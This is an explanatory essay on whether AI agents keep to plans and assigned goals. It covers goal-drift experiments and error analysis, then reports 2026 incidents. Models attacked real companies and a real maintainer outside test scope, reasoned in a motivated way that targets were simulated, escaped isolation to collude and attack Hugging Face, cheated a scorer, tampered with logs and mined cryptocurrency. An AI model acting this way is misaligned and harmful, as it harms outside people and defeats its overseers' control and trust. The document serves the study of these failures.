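Holding the agent to a fixed plan raised success only from 0.48 to 0.56. Allowing revisions helped more, as we would expect if leaving a plan is often sensible. The harnesses also did not always enforce plans strictly. In all but the sequential one, the ALFWorld prompts called the assigned step or plan a hint and told the agent to ignore it if the task required something else. The researchers did not check the order of the agent's actions in these conditions, because the harness handed out the steps in order, but they did measure how much of each plan the agent completed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 87% of the steps in its predefined plans and 81% in its hierarchical ones.

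The model did reasonably well when it chose how to plan. But on every set of tasks, its choices worked no better than assigning the same methods at random in the same proportions, so its success didn't come from matching the method to the task.

Search also gives the agent several attempts at each task, which can raise its success rate whether or not it follows a plan. The agent usually writes three or four plans and carries out each one in a fresh copy of the environment. A judge then picks the attempt that seems to have gone best, without seeing the official result. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.44 to 0.53. Even a perfect judge would have raised it only to 0.60, so for DeepSeek extra attempts explain only part of the gain from search.

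Extra attempts explain much more of the gain from search for Qwen. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 0.54 without a plan and 0.80 with search. Making three attempts without a plan and having a judge pick one would have given 0.76 with a perfect judge, and gave 0.66 with the real one. On SWE-bench Verified, both models did slightly better with three attempts and no plan than with search. Search is also hard to use outside a test, where Ana's assistant can't try three invitations to Ben from the same starting point and keep the best.

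The hierarchical harness is more relevant to ordinary work, because it raised DeepSeek's success to 0.84 without restarting the environment. It also called the model more often and generated more text than the agent without a plan. More computing did not always help, since on ALFWorld search used less text than the hierarchical harness and succeeded more often. But the researchers did not give the agent without a plan the same number of calls within a single attempt, so the gain could come from dividing the task into subgoals or from more reasoning about each step.

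## Whether agents keep the goal they were given or take on another

An agent that abandons its plan may still be pursuing the same goal. But the goal can change too, especially during a long job. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to keep her mornings free for writing, and over the following weeks her colleagues keep asking for meetings before noon. If the assistant grants one exception after another until the mornings are full, it has gradually departed from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift.

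### Keeping a goal under pressure

*Technical Report* measured goal drift in a trading simulation by giving an agent one goal and then reasons to pursue another. The agent managed a portfolio for an invented company. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the businesses it invested in. Each step represented three months of trading. The stocks fell into two groups, so buying for one goal meant neglecting the other.

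In some runs, the agent also received news stories about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors and employees, all favouring the other goal. None of these messages contained an instruction to change goals. While preparing them, the researchers noticed that appeals to helpfulness, such as an argument that higher profits would help pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

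The score compares each run with one that had no such messages:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

The four models in the study all date from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was to make profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two stronger models, drifted most from the profit goal. When the researchers told the agents that this was their "one and only goal", drift almost disappeared. Some of the earlier drift may have been a fair reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager whose investors complain about emissions has some reason to consider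 them.

A harder version gave the agent a temporary goal of making profits, as a step toward cutting emissions later. The agent had to notice when it had made enough and switch to cutting emissions. It also had to sell the polluting stocks it had bought along the way, so the researchers added a second score for drift through inaction, based on how much of the old portfolio the agent still held at the end.

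Even with the strongly worded goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. In 240 attempts, some after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put less of its budget toward the original goal than in the comparison runs. Its only lapse was keeping a few old stocks in the most difficult conditions. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but it kept more of the wrong ones the longer it had pursued profits.

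To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-making phase with filler text of the same length. Agents drifted much less in nearly every case, which suggests that the goal's distance back in the prompt does not explain the drift alone. In another test, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text. Agents drifted more when they saw more of their own earlier replies, which suggests that they were copying their past behaviour. Finally, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the comparisons in the last two tests were not statistically significant, so they only suggest an explanation.

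If the explanation is right, these agents had not adopted profit as a new goal. They followed a routine instead of their original goal, like the calendar agents that kept sending a call because it had worked before. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would look for other ways to make money if its usual stocks stopped being profitable, but the simulation did not test this.

The researchers considered their simulation too simple for later models, and more recent agents have kept to a task for much longer. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models spent roughly 10 to 34 hours on cybersecurity exercises and tried only to solve them, but they pursued the task into places where nobody had meant them to go.

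### Consistent and random errors

An agent's failures need not lead toward any other goal. They may simply scatter. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two possibilities by splitting a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Suppose Ana needs a 60-minute meeting and gives each of three agents the same request many times.

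| Agent | Lengths it books (minutes) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Second | 50 or 70, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Third | 60 or 80, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The last column shows what the paper calls "error-incoherence". The first agent always errs in the same direction, as it might if it were trying to fill Ana's calendar. The second makes errors just as large but favours neither longer nor shorter meetings. In the paper's terms, failures like the first agent's look like pursuing a wrong objective, while failures like the second's resemble industrial accidents.

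The title refers to a theory Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger, which is consistent with the theory. If deployed agents follow the same pattern, the failures of future models should look more like accidents and less like schemes.

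One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that the measure is a proportion. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 15. Variance makes up 20% of the small model's error and 75% of the large model's, even though the large model is both less random and less biased. The large model's remaining bias could also matter more than its size suggests if it appears only when the stakes are high.

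The result also depends on whether researchers measure actions or outcomes. An agent determined to get the Cedar room might ask a colleague to switch rooms in one attempt, cancel the colleague's booking in another, and claim in a third that the boss needs the room. Its actions vary a lot but always serve the same end. Based on Soares's argument, we should expect this from a system that pursues a goal past obstacles, so highly varied actions would not be evidence that it lacks a goal.

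An agent can also be consistent without having a goal. The calendar agents that kept writing "attendees" repeated the mistake because they were copying an old call, and they would have scored as highly biased. Researchers can learn about goals from the split only if they start an agent from the same situation many times, record the outcome it works toward, and then change whether its actions lead to that outcome. The investigations of several incidents in 2026 included experiments of roughly this kind.

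### Going too far or wanting something else

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange a meeting, and it cancels a colleague's booking to get her the room. She would have forbidden this, but the assistant was still pursuing the goal she gave it, only too far. If it keeps cancelling bookings after Ana has her room, or does so while working on her expenses, the meeting no longer explains its behaviour, which suggests that it has a new goal. Pursuing an assigned goal too far can do just as much damage, but the remedies differ, because clearer limits or permission to give up should help an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

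A single harmful act seldom shows whether an agent took its assigned goal too far or adopted a new one. Changing the assignment can help distinguish the two. An agent that is merely going too far should stop once the task is finished or withdrawn, and should take a permitted route if one works as well. An agent with a new goal should keep pursuing it despite those changes, and should pursue it again under unrelated assignments.

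All but one of the cases below took place in cybersecurity tests, where the agent's job is to break into something, so hacking was not in itself a departure from the goal. The problem was that the agents attacked people and companies outside the test. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's agents reached these targets by finding a path out of their containment, while tests at Anthropic had an internet connection by accident and the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

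### Taking the real world for an exercise

Anthropic's incidents occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the exercise included.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided early on that it could reach its target by placing harmful software in a public repository. It spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to get an account there, changing its approach each time something blocked it. When it succeeded, 15 outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real company's database. It wrote throughout the session that it was working in a simulation.

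At first, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after a more thorough assessment in September 2026. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the model had received, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

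Mythos 5 took security companies' automated scanners for participants in a staged hacking exercise when they installed its software. Script theory predicts this kind of mistake when an agent takes a new situation for a familiar one. The character view predicts it too, since a contestant in a hacking game assumes that everything it meets is part of the game. A planner that believed it was in a simulation would also have carried on.

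The planning explanation is the easiest to test, because if it is right, changing the model's belief should change its action. Anthropic edited the latest results to point more clearly to the real internet, then restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. So what the model wrote about its surroundings had little influence on what it did.

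When the results included a more explicit correction, stating that the model was connected to a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent still pursuing the flag, but now with a reason to avoid real targets, would search like this, while an interrupted script would not.

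In another experiment, researchers measured how long an instruction lasts. They inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then let it continue from points close to a harmful action.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

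The reminder was still in the model's prompt after three turns, so the model hadn't lost access to it. The model's own continued activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did, much as in the trading simulation, although Mythos 5 is far more capable than any model tested there. The replays began from a history that already contained harmful steps, so the rates don't show how an agent without that history would respond to the same reminder.

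The model's answers changed along with its activity. When copies of Mythos 5 were asked, shortly after it settled on its plan, whether they might be affecting real systems, they acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of their answers. By the time it released the software, they almost never did. The figure rose to about 40% when the harness replaced the long history with a summary for the second time, though the first summary had not raised it.

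### Two models that responded to the facts

Two other Claude models behaved more as the planning view would predict. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was reckless not to check its assumption, but its mistake followed from a false belief, and correcting that belief changed what it did.

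The second was an internal research model whose assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model searched for it, reached the public internet, and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

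That ending was partly luck. When the researchers replayed the last part from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never backed off when they replaced the real company name with an invented one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. The same model could therefore continue or back off in the same situation, which is the random part of the error, but its behavior also depended on the facts it was given and on what its reasoning had already concluded.

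The investigators also changed the instructions to say that if a fault made the task impossible, this model could end it with a special command and lose nothing. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is the clearest evidence in any of the incidents that an agent was pursuing its assignment too far and had not taken on breaking into things as a goal of its own, since an agent with that goal would have had no reason to quit.

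The agent was less willing to quit later on. In replays that started from the point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

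Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence in the four incidents. It could not find a single cause in the models' training. Examples of biased reasoning appeared in the reinforcement learning records but did not become more common during training, which is some evidence against the idea that the rewards taught it directly.

### When the target was a real person

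The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also involved Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 attempts. In the worst attempt, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

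Here too the model described its victim as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that mattered. They replaced the history of the attempt with a summary, as harnesses routinely do when a prompt gets too long, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access then supplied the results of the model's actions.

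Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped when the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, but still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The model may have been planning and given little weight to harming a stranger. Facts about harm would then not change its plan, but an order would. This fits with Mythos 5 mostly citing practical barriers when it did not complete an attack in other tests. It fits the additions less well, because if the maintainer had nothing to do with the test, the model had little reason to think that attacking the project would lead to the flag. An agent choosing its actions to get the flag should have started to doubt that the attack would help, whether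 or not it cared about the maintainer. Continuing regardless looks more like following a script, or like the momentum that made the scope reminder's effect fade.

On the character view, the model's answers differ from its actions because a direct question brings out the honest assistant of ordinary conversations, while a long technical exercise brings out a different character. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions, but they lack the training details needed to check this. It would also help to present the same facts in a different story, for instance as a safety inspection instead of a contest.

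Six of the seven models in this comparison attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would hurt a real person. The apparent size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent for the rest.

### Reasoning toward the convenient answer

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from models' answers. Some treated ordinary programming habits, such as using AI coding tools, as signs of a trap. Others were circular: the exercise must have a solution, attacking the maintainer seems to be the only way forward, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

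All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers saw favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If Mythos 5 had only been bad at weighing evidence, we would expect some mistakes in each direction, as with the agent that books 50 or 70 minutes equally often. Lack of ability is also unlikely to explain the errors, since Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably motivated by finishing the task.

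This complicates the earlier tests of planning, which assume that an agent has beliefs and acts on them. If the goal also shapes the beliefs, an agent can plan competently and still ignore a change because noticing it would mean giving up. From outside, that can look just like following a script. One way to tell them apart would be to arrange the evidence so that the truth helps the agent reach its goal. An agent stuck in a routine should still ignore signs of reality, whereas a motivated reasoner should start to read them well.

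The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. The middle column below shows the share of attempts in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. The last column shows the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they did not carry out the attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
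|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 seems to have held back largely because it found no workable attack. A more capable model with the same restraint might have found one. Consistent with this, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

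The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret because those models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of attempts. The newer models may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because in 89% of attempts it correctly stated that its tools' results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had thought the results were real, but its attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

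### Working on the score instead of the task

The OpenAI incident is harder to describe as agents pursuing an assigned goal too far. In July 2026, the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

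METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way of cheating on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs in the process. They apparently carried out the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

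Fooling a scorer doesn't solve a cybersecurity problem, so these agents were no longer working on the problems as their developers understood them. They may have misread the assignment as "get a high score" and gone too far in pursuing it. Or training may have made a high score a goal of their own, and the prompt only gave them a chance to pursue it. The reward experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows that training can have this effect, since the later version of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed its grader rewarded.

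Removing the score would help show whether agents had misread the assignment or wanted the score itself. If agents knew that nobody would record their results but that a company needed the problems solved, those that had misread the assignment should go back to solving the problems. Agents that wanted the score would have no reason to continue, or might look for another scorer to please.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a shared channel, divided up research and kept at it for days. It is hard to think of a stored routine for this, which favours the planning view over replay. But replay may explain how the effort spread. An agent that came across thousands of messages about the attack had many examples to imitate, so the 700 participants should not be counted as 700 independent decisions. Perhaps only a few agents worked out a plan and a larger number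 copied them.

At least one agent declined to join because it considered the activity malicious. On the character view, what each agent had read before deciding may have pushed it toward a different role, but a chance difference early in its reasoning could have done the same. The written record is also less reliable here than in the other cases, because 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, according to noze.

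### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

LawZero describes an Alibaba agent that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. This case looks most like an agent with a goal of its own. The mining was not part of a hacking exercise and did not count toward a test score, and it produces money, which is useful for almost any purpose.

Yet Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had also looked for cryptocurrency during its exercise. It needed the money to pay for a phone number, the number to register an email address, the address to create an account, and the account to get the flag. The search for money was therefore a subgoal of the assigned task, though without the full record it would have been alarming evidence of a new goal.

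LawZero's brief account doesn't supply such a chain for the Alibaba agent, but one can be constructed under each view. The agent may have been gathering resources for its task, or training may have turned a useful subgoal into something it pursued for its own sake. On the replay view, the web has many instructions for mining cryptocurrency on powerful hardware, and an agent running on such hardware could have started a familiar procedure without wanting the proceeds. On the character view, the agent may have been imitating the runaway machines of fiction, which acquire money and computing power.

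A script follower might leave the coins untouched, an agent pursuing its assigned task would spend them on it, and an agent that valued resources for themselves would try to keep them or get more. A stronger test would be to give the same agent unrelated assignments that require no money, with different names and stories, on machines where mining is possible but slows down the work. If the agent kept mining under all of them, found new ways to mine when the old one stopped working, and continued after its task had ended, it would be hard to deny that it had a goal nobody had given it.
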